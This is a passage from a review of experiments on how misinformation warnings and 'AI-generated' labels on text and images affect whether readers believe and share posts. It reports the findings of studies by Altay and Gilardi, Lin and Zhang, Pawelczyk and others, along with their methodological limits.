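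All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's warning lowered trust by 0.16, the fact-checkers' by 0.13, the other users' by 0.12 and the platform's by 0.11. The differences between the warnings were not statistically significant after Horne corrected for multiple comparisons. So people seem to have responded mainly to the claim that the post was false, whoever made it. They also kept paying attention to the posts themselves, since the false posts that were trusted most without warnings were still trusted most with warnings.

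The issuer mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, the AI's warning reduced trust by 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of warnings from fact-checkers (0.21) or other users (0.20). The platform's warning had no clear effect. People who trusted news organisations responded about equally to all four warnings. Someone who thinks journalists are biased may see an AI as neutral, which would fit the machine heuristic. But attitudes to AI may have changed a lot since the spring of 2023, and an earlier study that Horne cites found that AI warnings discouraged sharing the least.

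In Horne's experiment, the AI's warnings were always correct, so people were right to believe them. If an AI tool made more mistakes than fact-checkers, people who distrusted the news would be trusting the less reliable issuer. To test whether trust in the issuer was calibrated, researchers would have to vary each issuer's accuracy and see whether people noticed.

### Graded verdicts

Many posts are only partly true, and a fact-checker may not be certain. A label could show this with a probability. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 537 Americans, who each read one of six social media posts about health. Participants rated the post from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw a verdict from a fictitious AI assistant and then rated the post again.

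Half of the verdicts were only the word "true" or "false". The others showed a pie chart with the probability that the claim was true, which ranged from 60% to 95% for true claims and from 5% to 40% for false ones. The assistant also explained its verdict. Some participants read that it had considered the post's factual accuracy, writing style and emotional tone. Others read that it had considered the source's reputation and history and the number of likes and shares.

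When the assistant called a post false or probably false, people moved an average of 3.36 points towards disbelief, and 56% switched from thinking the post was true to thinking it was false. When it called a post true or probably true, people moved an average of 1.76 points towards belief. This shift may have been smaller because most people already found the posts believable. The type of explanation made no clear difference to how far people moved, though those who read about the post's source and likes felt less well informed.

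Tang and colleagues conclude that the graded verdicts led to more nuanced opinions and made people more eager to use the system. That is promising, because a reader who sees "60% likely to be true" should be less confident than one who sees "95%". But the researchers chose the percentages at random within each range, so a higher number didn't mean stronger evidence. The verdict also always pointed in the right direction. Participants who gave more moderate ratings after seeing moderate percentages were following the number, and the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed if it was wrong.

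### Evidence from real platforms

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteer users write Community Notes on misleading posts. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

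Warnings from fact-checkers can also arrive late. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to apply its "Disputed" tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story. By then, many people would have seen the ward story without a warning, perhaps next to other posts that had one. Tang and colleagues cite research suggesting that notes have also harmed the emotional climate on the platform where they appear.

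*Fact-checking works* (2024), from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, gives Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post and see a warning that fact-checkers have found it to be false. At least 53% of these users in Europe, and 59% in Spain, decide not to share it. Without a comparison group, these percentages don't show how many people the warning persuaded. Some might have changed their minds after any interruption, even a message asking whether they were sure. As with covers, a fall in sharing, whether from these warnings or from Community Notes, doesn't show that anyone judges posts better.

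### Borrowed discernment

Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment helps separate the labels' effect from readers' own judgment. Without stamps, participants were willing to share 40.9% of true headlines and 29.8% of false ones, a gap of about 11 percentage points. When some headlines were stamped "FALSE", the gap across all headlines, stamped or not, more than doubled to about 23 points. With both "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps, it was about 26 points.

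But all of the improvement came from the headlines that fact-checkers had already sorted. Among headlines without stamps, the gap was about 8 points in both groups that saw stamps, slightly smaller than in the group that saw none. It should have grown if the stamps had made people read more carefully. The first experiment shows the same pattern for belief. The gap between ratings of true and false headlines without tags was 0.31 whether or not other headlines carried tags.

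Readers relied on the fact-checkers' judgment without getting better at spotting false content themselves. They are therefore unprotected once the label is gone, like the people in the earlier example who got the ward story in a private message. In one experiment, participants who had seen false articles with warnings saw the same articles two weeks later without the warnings, and many believed the articles.

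## Labels that say a text was written by AI

An "AI-generated" tag, unlike a veracity label, is added without checking the claim, so if it helps people tell true text from false, the improvement has to come from readers' own judgment.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports the experiments that later researchers usually cite. The experiments began almost three years ago, in August 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for nine months, and included 4,976 people. Earlier researchers had labelled only human-written headlines or had left out false ones. Altay and Gilardi used true and false headlines written by both people and AI, so they could see whether a label affected these kinds of headline differently.

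### Right, missing and wrong labels

In the first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, with a picture but no source. Half were true headlines from mainstream news outlets, and half were false ones from fact-checking sites. Each story had two versions of its headline, the original and one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 6, and the rest rated how likely they would be to share them.

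One group saw no labels. Another saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all eight AI-written headlines. A third saw the label on only four of the eight, as might happen on a platform that fails to detect some AI content. A fourth saw it on four AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on four human-written ones. The last group saw no AI labels, but all eight of its false headlines were labeled as false.

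The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, while the "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines. On the accuracy question alone, it lowered ratings by 0.21 points. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones, and the AI label left that gap roughly unchanged. The "false" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no clear effect on true ones, so it would have widened the gap to about 1.9 points.

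Without labels, people also rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written headlines for the same stories. The AI label almost exactly cancelled that advantage. Since the stories were the same, the advantage presumably came from clearer or more careful wording rather than better facts. The label arguably corrected a small mistake about style, but it didn't help people judge which stories were true, which is much more important.

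In the group with missing labels, people rated labelled AI headlines 0.14 points lower than unlabelled ones on a combined measure of accuracy and sharing. They rated the unlabelled headlines no higher than people in the group without any labels did. Altay and Gilardi therefore found no equivalent of the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some headlines make the others more believable. Seeing AI labels also did not lower people's trust in news or journalists.

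Human-written headlines mistakenly labeled as AI-written scored 0.12 to 0.20 points lower, depending on the comparison, about the same drop as for headlines that AI did write. The drop tended to be larger for true headlines. If a detector mistook a reporter's work for AI writing, the label would therefore lower its score about as much as if AI had written it.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

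The label "AI-generated" could describe an article that a journalist wrote and a chatbot tidied up, or one that nobody read before it went online. In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain to find out which meaning readers assume. They gave some participants a definition of the label before showing them ten headlines.

| What participants read about the label | Effect of the label on ratings, in points on a six-point scale |
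|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No clear effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No clear effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

The label made people doubtful only if they had no definition or if the definition described full automation. People seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise. When asked what the label meant, participants without a definition agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article, and were much less inclined to think that AI had chosen the topic. The definition of full automation included both, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but these answers suggest that the writing mattered more.

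In a 2022 experiment that used human-written headlines, Chiara Longoni and colleagues told participants that "AI-generated" meant little or no human intervention. More recent work suggests that a label's wording matters. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which readers found news less credible when it was labeled "AI-generated" than when it was labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

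Altay and Gilardi call it unrealistic to assume that nobody checked a labelled article, because large news organisations mostly use AI under supervision. The assumption is more realistic for the labels that European law now requires, because the law exempts text under proper editorial oversight. European readers who make this assumption will therefore be right more often than participants were in 2024.

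A definition can protect a publisher from doubt whether or not the publisher is accurate. If the woman in the opening example learns that AI only polished the wording of the two local posts, she has less reason to doubt either the library's new hours or the closure of the maternity ward.

### Listing the sources

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed each of 1,483 Americans one of three real AI-written news articles, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The articles appeared under the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated the article, and some saw a list of links to the reports it was based on, which they could check.

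The label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but it had no measurable effect on how accurate or fair people thought the article was. This is a reasonable response if the article seems fine to readers but they wonder what else the outlet publishes without an editor.

The AI label lowered ratings of the outlet most among people who trusted the news most and knew most about how journalists work. It didn't lower ratings at all among people who distrusted the news, perhaps because they already thought the outlet had no editorial standards.

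Most of the label's negative effect on trust disappeared when the list of sources was present. Source lists therefore look promising, but they can reassure readers who never open a link, and someone who invents a story can add links too. Toff and Simon used no false stories, so their experiment can't show whether a source list would also increase trust in those.

### A sample of the British public

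Many of these experiments use volunteers from online panels. Toff and Simon's participants were younger, more educated and more comfortable with digital technology than Americans in general. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a panel recruited from randomly selected British addresses, so its results are a better guide to the whole population.

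In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The article looked like a BBC News page, and for about half of the readers it ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy, but did not measurably change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation. The label came at the end, so most people had probably finished reading before they saw it. Their lower ratings are unlikely to have come from reading the article more carefully.

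Wang and colleagues also gave about half of the participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. They expected it to strengthen the label's effect, but it weakened the effect on accuracy by 0.160 points. This implies that the label carried a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. Of the people who read the introduction, 53% had heard little or nothing about generative AI in recent months, or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024.

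### The average penalty

A 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Kim, Lee and Park also found that readers considered both news and its source slightly less credible when the label named AI, rather than a human, as the author. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, an earlier analysis of 30 experiments by Wang and Huang, found a small negative effect on credibility but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news.

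These averages come from comparing text labelled as AI-written with text labelled as human-written, but platforms usually leave human writing unlabelled. Some of the difference could come from a human byline raising credibility. That effect is probably small, because Altay and Gilardi left human-written headlines unlabelled and still found effects about the same size as Longoni's group did. They think readers assume a person wrote a headline unless a label says otherwise.

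Kim and colleagues found that the penalty from an AI label was larger when a person had written the article. Human writing may have qualities that readers give a person credit for but discount when they think a machine wrote it. Altay and Gilardi found no such difference for headlines, perhaps because a headline is too short to have much style. If the pattern is real for full articles, mistaken AI labels do more harm than correct ones.

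### Doubt without less persuasion

The Stanford experiment from the first section has since appeared in a journal as *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). Labels changed people's beliefs about who wrote a message but not their support for a policy. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Among those who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

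The 1,601 participants stated their support for a policy before and after reading a message of about 100 words. On average, the messages moved them 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, give the averages for each group:

| Average, in points out of 100 | AI label | Human label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy | 9.4 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
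| Judged accuracy of the message | 63.5 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Willingness to share it | 43.9 | 45.7 | 45.6 |

None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced persuasion by up to 1.73 points or increased it by up to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed almost a fifth of the messages' effect without the researchers detecting it, but it can't have removed most of it.

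The accuracy result is less surprising given the uncertainty in the estimate. The difference between the AI label and no label is uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction, so this experiment could have missed a drop as small as the one in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, where rated accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

The messages also had advantages that an ordinary post lacks. The label credited "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which sounds more like a recommendation than a warning. The researchers had asked the AI to include facts from two expert sources and a quotation from an expert, so each message included something like Toff and Simon's source list.

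Wang and colleagues' experiment is the clearer case of a label that lowered an article's rated accuracy without a detectable change in support for the policy. The simplest explanation is that the effect on support was too small to detect. Suppose each one-point drop in rated accuracy lowers support by 0.3 points. The label lowered rated accuracy by 0.163 points, so it should lower support by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The uncertainty in the estimate for support was about 0.09 points either way, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect that small.

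Judging whether an article is accurate is also different from deciding whether to support the policy it discusses. A reader may doubt a figure for the cost of basic income but still accept the argument that people shouldn't have to choose between heating and eating, or may find every fact accurate and oppose the policy on principle. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's ratings of a political message's quality don't necessarily match how much it persuades them.

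Another possibility is that the article persuaded hardly anyone. Everyone in Wang and colleagues' experiment read about basic income, and nobody stated their support beforehand, so there is no way to tell whether the article changed it. If it didn't, a label had no effect to reduce. This objection doesn't apply to Gallegos and colleagues, who measured a clear rise in support.

Other evidence on persuasion is mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments, with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong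 arguments partly made up for the loss.

This result suggests that labels may not protect people from AI propaganda. It also suggests that a health service may be able to label accurate AI-drafted leaflets without making them less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues tested only fact-corrected messages, so their result is stronger evidence about such leaflets than about propaganda.

### When a label helped false posts

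*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found an effect worse than making people doubt all posts equally. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote them all from articles on an official site that debunks scientific rumours. Four were true and four repeated the rumours. Half were about food safety and half about preventing disease.

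The survey software randomly showed each post with or without a label, so most participants saw both kinds. The label appeared in red above the text and read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". After each post, participants rated its reliability from 1 to 5.

Lin and Zhang expected the label to lower the credibility of false posts and raise that of true ones. The opposite happened. They report their results relative to true posts with a label, which therefore count as zero here:

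| | Without label | With label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | 0.09 | +0.71 |
| Gap between true and false | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

*Differences in credibility on a five-point scale, calculated from the coefficients in Lin and Zhang's model.*

People rated true posts as clearly more credible than false ones when there was no label, but rated the two about the same when there was one. False posts scored slightly higher with the label, but that difference could easily be chance. The label lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones, which is the reverse of calibration. Lin and Zhang call this a redistribution of credibility, a different use of the term from the one defined earlier, in which belief moves from labelled to unlabelled posts.

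Lin and Zhang suggest that the label may have triggered the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, and so made false claims look like neutral facts. They suggest it may also have reminded people that AI lacks human expertise and warmth, which made the explanations in true posts less convincing. But GPT-4 wrote both kinds of post in a similar popular style, so it is hard to see why readers would apply the first belief mainly to the false posts and the second mainly to the true ones.

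### Was it a pull towards the middle?

Readers didn't know which posts were false, so any explanation has to involve a difference they could see. The researchers had created one by choosing true posts that looked credible and false posts that looked doubtful. They asked 50 people to rate the credibility of 16 drafts, then kept true posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5.

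The label may simply make readers less sure of their own impressions, so that they rate every post nearer the middle. Posts that look true would then lose credibility, and posts that look doubtful would gain some. This would produce the pattern Lin and Zhang found, even if the label's effect did not depend on whether a post was true. If they had chosen true posts that looked doubtful and false posts that looked true, the same effect would have raised the ratings of the true posts and lowered those of the false ones, and the label would have seemed to help.

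The same posts appeared with and without the label, so the choice of posts can't explain the result without some pull on the ratings towards the middle. But a simple pull of that kind doesn't quite fit the numbers. If the labelled posts' ratings had met halfway between those of the unlabelled true and false posts, ratings would have fallen by 0.42 points for true posts and risen by the same amount for false ones. Instead, they fell by half that for true posts and rose by much more than 0.42 for false ones, so the average rating went up by about a quarter of a point.

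For participants of typical age, sex and education, the estimated credibility ratings of labelled posts were roughly 3.5 or higher, above the scale's midpoint of 3. Readers seem to have found these posts fairly credible whatever they contained, which suggests some trust in AI as well as a weaker response to the content.

Differences by participants' attitudes towards AI support this. Among people whose views of AI were one standard deviation less negative than average, the label raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.42 points, compared with 0.69 points among people whose views were one standard deviation more negative than average. The label lowered the credibility of true food posts by 0.19 points in the first group and 0.44 points in the second.

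The label still made people's judgement worse if it led them to discount differences they would otherwise have noticed, whether or not trust in AI also played a part. But the explanation affects how far the result applies. If the label pulled ratings towards a common value, it would do little harm where people can't tell true posts from false ones anyway, and most harm where the false posts are obviously dubious.

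### Eight posts and one question

The experiment used only two true and two false posts on each topic, and results differed considerably between topics. For people with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.05 points. The rise for false disease posts must have been only about 0.4 to produce the overall figure. One unusual post about washing food could account for much of the effect. Lin and Zhang tested whether results varied between posts and found no clear sign that they did, but they acknowledge that the test had little power with only eight posts.

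Lin and Zhang measured credibility with one question per post. Careless answers would normally reduce the difference in ratings between true and false posts, but they wouldn't make it disappear only when a label was present. A more serious problem is that it's unclear what participants meant by "reliable". Toff and Simon's readers separated an article's accuracy from its publisher's trustworthiness, and one question can't show which of these Lin and Zhang's participants were rating.

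The wording may also have mattered. A notice that a post "was detected" as AI-generated could suggest that the platform had examined the post and decided to leave it up. Some readers may have taken that as mild approval.

Lin and Zhang collected their data between March and May 2024, more than a year before China's labelling rules took effect. Chinese readers have seen many more AI labels since then and may now respond to them differently.

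Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, reported a similar experiment from the same spring with a different result. They recruited 957 people through the same Chinese survey platform and kept 800 after excluding those who had finished too quickly. Each participant used a seven-point scale to rate a true and a false news story and a true and a false advertisement, all about health or food. Half saw all four items with the label "Content generated by AI", and the other half saw them without it.

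On average, true items scored 5.31 for accuracy with the label and 5.33 without it, while false items scored 4.18 with the label and 4.17 without. The gap between true and false items was 1.13 points with the label and 1.16 without. If the label had produced the effect that Lin and Zhang found, the gap would have disappeared in the labeled group.

The label had a similar but weaker effect on people's willingness to share. It made them slightly less willing to share true items and, on average, slightly more willing to share false ones, so the gap between the two shrank from about 1.3 points to 1.0. That change was statistically significant but very small compared with how widely answers varied.

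Li and Yang finished recruiting the group with labels before they began recruiting the group without them, so the two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. These differences could raise or lower one group's ratings, but they are less likely to hide the collapse of a gap measured within each person.

Some of the disagreement may come from whether participants saw both labelled and unlabelled posts. Lin and Zhang's participants mostly saw both, which made the label stand out and perhaps led them to think they should use it. Each of Li and Yang's participants saw only one kind. In the 2022 experiment by Longoni's group, the AI label lowered rated accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one type of label and by 3.63 points when they saw both AI and human labels. Real feeds mix labelled and unlabelled posts, so Lin and Zhang's design is more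 realistic in this respect.

Even so, an effect that nearly doubles is very different from a gap that vanishes. Lin and Zhang's result is best treated as a warning about what a label might do until someone repeats the experiment with many more posts, including true ones that sound unlikely and false ones that sound plausible.

### Which experiments could have found better discernment

The results can be sorted by the patterns defined earlier. These researchers mostly compared average ratings instead of calculating d' and c, so the gap between the ratings of true and false texts must serve as a proxy for discernment.

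| Experiment | Did it include false texts? | What the AI label did | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | Yes | Lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike | Uniform doubt |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment, no definition or full automation | Yes | Lowered ratings slightly | Probably uniform doubt |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment, partial use of AI | Yes | No clear change | No effect |
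| Toff and Simon | No | Lowered trust in the outlet but not rated accuracy | No effect on accuracy, but discernment untested |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Lowered rated accuracy | Doubt, but discernment untested |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No | No clear change | No effect, but discernment untested |
| Li and Yang | Yes | No clear change in rated accuracy | No effect |
| Lin and Zhang | Yes | Lowered ratings of true posts and raised those of false ones | The reverse of calibration |

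Toff and Simon, Wang and colleagues, and Gallegos and colleagues used no false texts, so they could not have detected whether labels made readers better at telling true texts from false ones. Wang and colleagues' readers may have marked down the article on basic income out of a general suspicion of AI. They may also have become more critical readers who would have marked down a false article far more. Results from one article can't show which explanation is right. An average penalty from a meta-analysis can't either, because it doesn't show whether the penalty fell mainly on false texts.

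The experiments that did include false texts found no sign that the label helped people calibrate their trust. Li and Yang could have missed a small improvement, because their estimate of the label's effect on the gap was uncertain by about 0.2 points either way. The label might have widened the 1.16-point gap by up to about 0.17 points. A gain of that size would be useful on a large platform, but it is much smaller than the 0.58 points by which the "false" label widened the gap in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, which used a shorter scale.

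AI labels also didn't measurably increase belief in unlabelled text. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, they raised the ratings of unlabelled headlines by 0.04 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.11. Participants had read beforehand that any AI-generated headlines they saw would carry a label, so they had good reason to think the unlabelled ones were written by humans. If they had believed human writing to be much more accurate than AI writing, they should have rated those headlines clearly higher.

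These results support the sceptics' claim that most readers apply a general belief about AI to everything with the label. But the conditions made it hard for readers to do anything else. Altay and Gilardi's participants judged a headline and a picture with no named source, and the median participant finished the whole survey in six minutes.

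## Labels on AI-generated images and video

People treat photographs as evidence, so an AI-origin label on a realistic picture is more directly relevant to whether a post is true than the same label on its text. For example, a false story about a maternity ward closing would be much more convincing with a photograph of the ward's locked door with a closure notice taped to it.

Such a label should cancel the picture's effect on the reader's belief. Suppose the woman in the opening example gives the ward story a 50% chance of being true, and thinks such a photograph is nine times as likely to turn up if the ward has closed as if it hasn't. Seeing the photograph should raise her estimate to 90%. If she then learns that AI made it, she should return to about 50%. She should go lower only if people use AI pictures more often for false stories than for true ones.

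An ideal label would make people ignore a fake picture without turning them against the claim it accompanies. To check whether a label does this, researchers need to measure what people would believe without the picture, and few experiments have done so.

### Describing the process or warning of harm

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of label wording. Process-based labels describe how content was made, for example with AI or by digital editing, while harm-based labels warn that it could mislead people.

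The researchers ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
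|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Digitally altered and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |

*Compared with posts that carried no label, from Wittenberg and colleagues.*

Every label lowered belief. "Manipulated" had a clearly larger effect than "AI-Generated", while the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The word "Manipulated" may suggest a motive. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people linked "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" with an intention to mislead, but took "AI Generated" to describe only how the content was made.

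The second experiment combined the two kinds of message. On average, mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations, and warning that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.14. A label with both messages had the largest effect, although neither message strengthened the effect of the other.

The "AI-Generated" label had no clear effect on what people intended to do with the post. In the first experiment, its estimated effect on willingness to share was −0.04 standard deviations, while each of the three labels that didn't mention AI made people less willing to share. Someone might share a picture of a celebrity because it is funny, whether or not it is real, but hesitate if it is labeled false.

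The estimates are too uncertain to show that AI labels change belief but not sharing. In the first experiment, the label's effect on sharing could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.15 to +0.08, a range that includes its effect on belief. The researchers also measured intentions, not behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 105 participants found more detailed labels on AI images more transparent, but the extra detail didn't change how much they engaged with the images.

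Because every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, the researchers couldn't measure discernment.

### Real photographs among the fakes

Six of the twelve posts in Pawelczyk and colleagues' German experiment showed news photographs of real events, such as Donald Trump wearing a safety vest and the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer getting a red card. The other six showed generated or altered images that fact-checkers at the news agency dpa had exposed. One showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six fakes, chosen at random, carried one. The researchers converted participants' answers to a scale from 0 (the event definitely didn't happen) to 1 (it definitely did).

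| Images | Average belief that the event took place |
|---|---|
| Real photographs, no label | 0.63 |
| AI images, no label | 0.27 |
| AI images, "AI-generated" | 0.18 |
| AI images, "Misleading" | 0.18 |

*Calculated from Pawelczyk and colleagues' averages for each image.*

Both labels lowered belief in the fakes by about 0.09, which widened the gap in belief between real and fake images from about 0.35 to 0.45. AI labels on headlines produced no such improvement. The labels worked better here because every AI image in this experiment showed an event that hadn't happened, and every photograph showed one that had. The "AI-generated" label was therefore as informative as a fact-checker's verdict, and people were right to believe the labeled images less.

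There is little sign that the labels made people better at judging images for themselves. For unlabeled images, the gap between real and fake was only about 0.01 larger among people who had seen labels on other images, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The "AI-generated" label also reduced belief most for pictures that more people believed without it. It cut belief in the Tyson picture from 0.39 to 0.26. It cut belief in a picture of British police and imams only from 0.11 to 0.09, because few people had believed that picture to begin with.

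The two labels had an equal effect, but the "Misleading" label also told people, in smaller text, that the post contained AI-generated media. The experiment therefore tested only whether calling a post misleading adds anything to disclosing AI, and found no sign that it does. The estimates were also imprecise. The plausible range was −0.42 to −0.13 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and −0.39 to −0.17 for "Misleading", so the extra effect could be as large as the one Wittenberg and colleagues found.

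An AI-origin label can be wrong even when a picture is deceptive. In one of the fakes, someone had changed the words "Free Palestine" on a sign held by the activist Greta Thunberg, possibly with ordinary photo-editing software. If so, "Misleading" would have been an accurate label, but "AI-generated" would not.

### The implied authenticity effect

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the possibility that labelling some media could make unlabelled media seem genuine, which it called the "implied un-manipulated effect".

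Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small implied authenticity effect. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher than people who hadn't, about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for AI images, but the rise for AI images was not statistically significant, and the data can't show whether the two rises differ.

These numbers make it possible to estimate how many AI images a platform must label before the labels reduce belief in AI images overall. Suppose it labels a share *q* of them. Belief in each labelled image falls by 0.091, and belief in each unlabelled one rises by *s*. The effects cancel when

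0.091 × q = s × (1 − q), which gives q = s / (s + 0.091)

Labels would slightly increase average belief in AI images if the share of those images carrying labels were below a break-even point. That point is about 11% using the rise of 0.011 that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured for unlabelled AI images, or about 17% using the average rise of 0.019 for all unlabelled images. In the experiment, half of the fakes carried labels, and average belief in all the fakes, labelled or not, fell by about 0.04.

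Even on these figures, the true break-even points are probably a little higher, because the researchers estimated the direct effect by comparing labelled fakes with all unlabelled ones, including those that people in the labelled groups had come to believe slightly more. Correcting for this would raise the break-even points by up to two percentage points.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that the spillover stays the same however many images the platform labels. As with fact-check warnings, the spillover should shrink when labels are rare. The calculation also assumes that people see labelled and unlabelled fakes equally often and that all fakes are equally harmful. A platform that labelled only the most widely shared 5% might do far more good than the formula implies.

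Finally, the formula leaves out the benefit of people believing real photographs more. Participants gave real photographs an average of only 0.63, so they could become much more trusting of them without becoming gullible. If a feed contains as many real photographs as fakes, the gain of 0.024 on each real photograph outweighs the loss of 0.011 on each unlabelled fake, so labels improve people's beliefs overall at any level of coverage.

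### True pictures with false captions

That conclusion depends on real photographs telling the truth, and many misleading posts use real photographs with false captions. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed an experiment to separate a picture's origin from the truth of the claim beside it. In April 2025, 1,354 people judged 24 posts, with six of each combination:

| | True claim | False claim |
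|---|---|---|
| **Human-made image** | People tried to save ballots from an arson attack in Vancouver, Washington | Someone saw an unknown species in Chernobyl |
| **AI-generated image** | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | A mob of migrants stormed a hospital in Birmingham |

*Examples from Höltervennhoff and colleagues.*

One group saw a label on every AI image, and a control group saw no labels. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call this overreliance, because participants used the label to judge the claim even though the label only described the image.

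The clearest mistake is that people believed false claims more when the images were human-made. A real photograph of an odd-looking animal doesn't show that anyone found it in Chernobyl. It is harder to tell whether people were wrong to doubt true claims more when the images were AI-generated. If a picture had helped convince people that Lady Gaga would be in *Wednesday*, they should have become less sure after learning that AI made it, even though the claim was true. To find out whether they became too doubtful, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the captions without pictures.

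The instructions may have encouraged people to rely on the labels. Participants knew their task was to identify false claims, and those in the labelled group also knew the platform had a system for labelling AI images. Someone scrolling for entertainment might pay less attention to a label or draw a weaker conclusion from its absence.

Other large experiments partly support these results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels on AI images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. When only some AI images had labels, people also thought the unlabelled content was more authentic.

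*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found a different result with political images. The labels led participants to think that humans had played a smaller part in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. But the labels had no measurable effect on how truthful participants thought the images were or on whether they intended to engage with them. Participants seem to have judged an image's origin separately from its truth, which would be sensible for an illustration but not for a supposed news photograph.

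In a follow-up experiment, Sanderson and colleagues found almost no implied authenticity effect overall. They attribute this to labels on some AI images making unlabelled ones seem more authentic, while also reminding people that fakes exist and making them more sceptical. If both reactions are real, a small change in the number or wording of labels could make one outweigh the other, which might explain why other researchers have found a small positive effect. This explanation is less certain than the near-zero result, because separating an effect into two opposing parts requires stronger assumptions than measuring the total.

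### Taking a real photograph for a fake

People also weigh labels against their own guesses about where a picture came from, and those guesses are often poor. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake in a set of five videos, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

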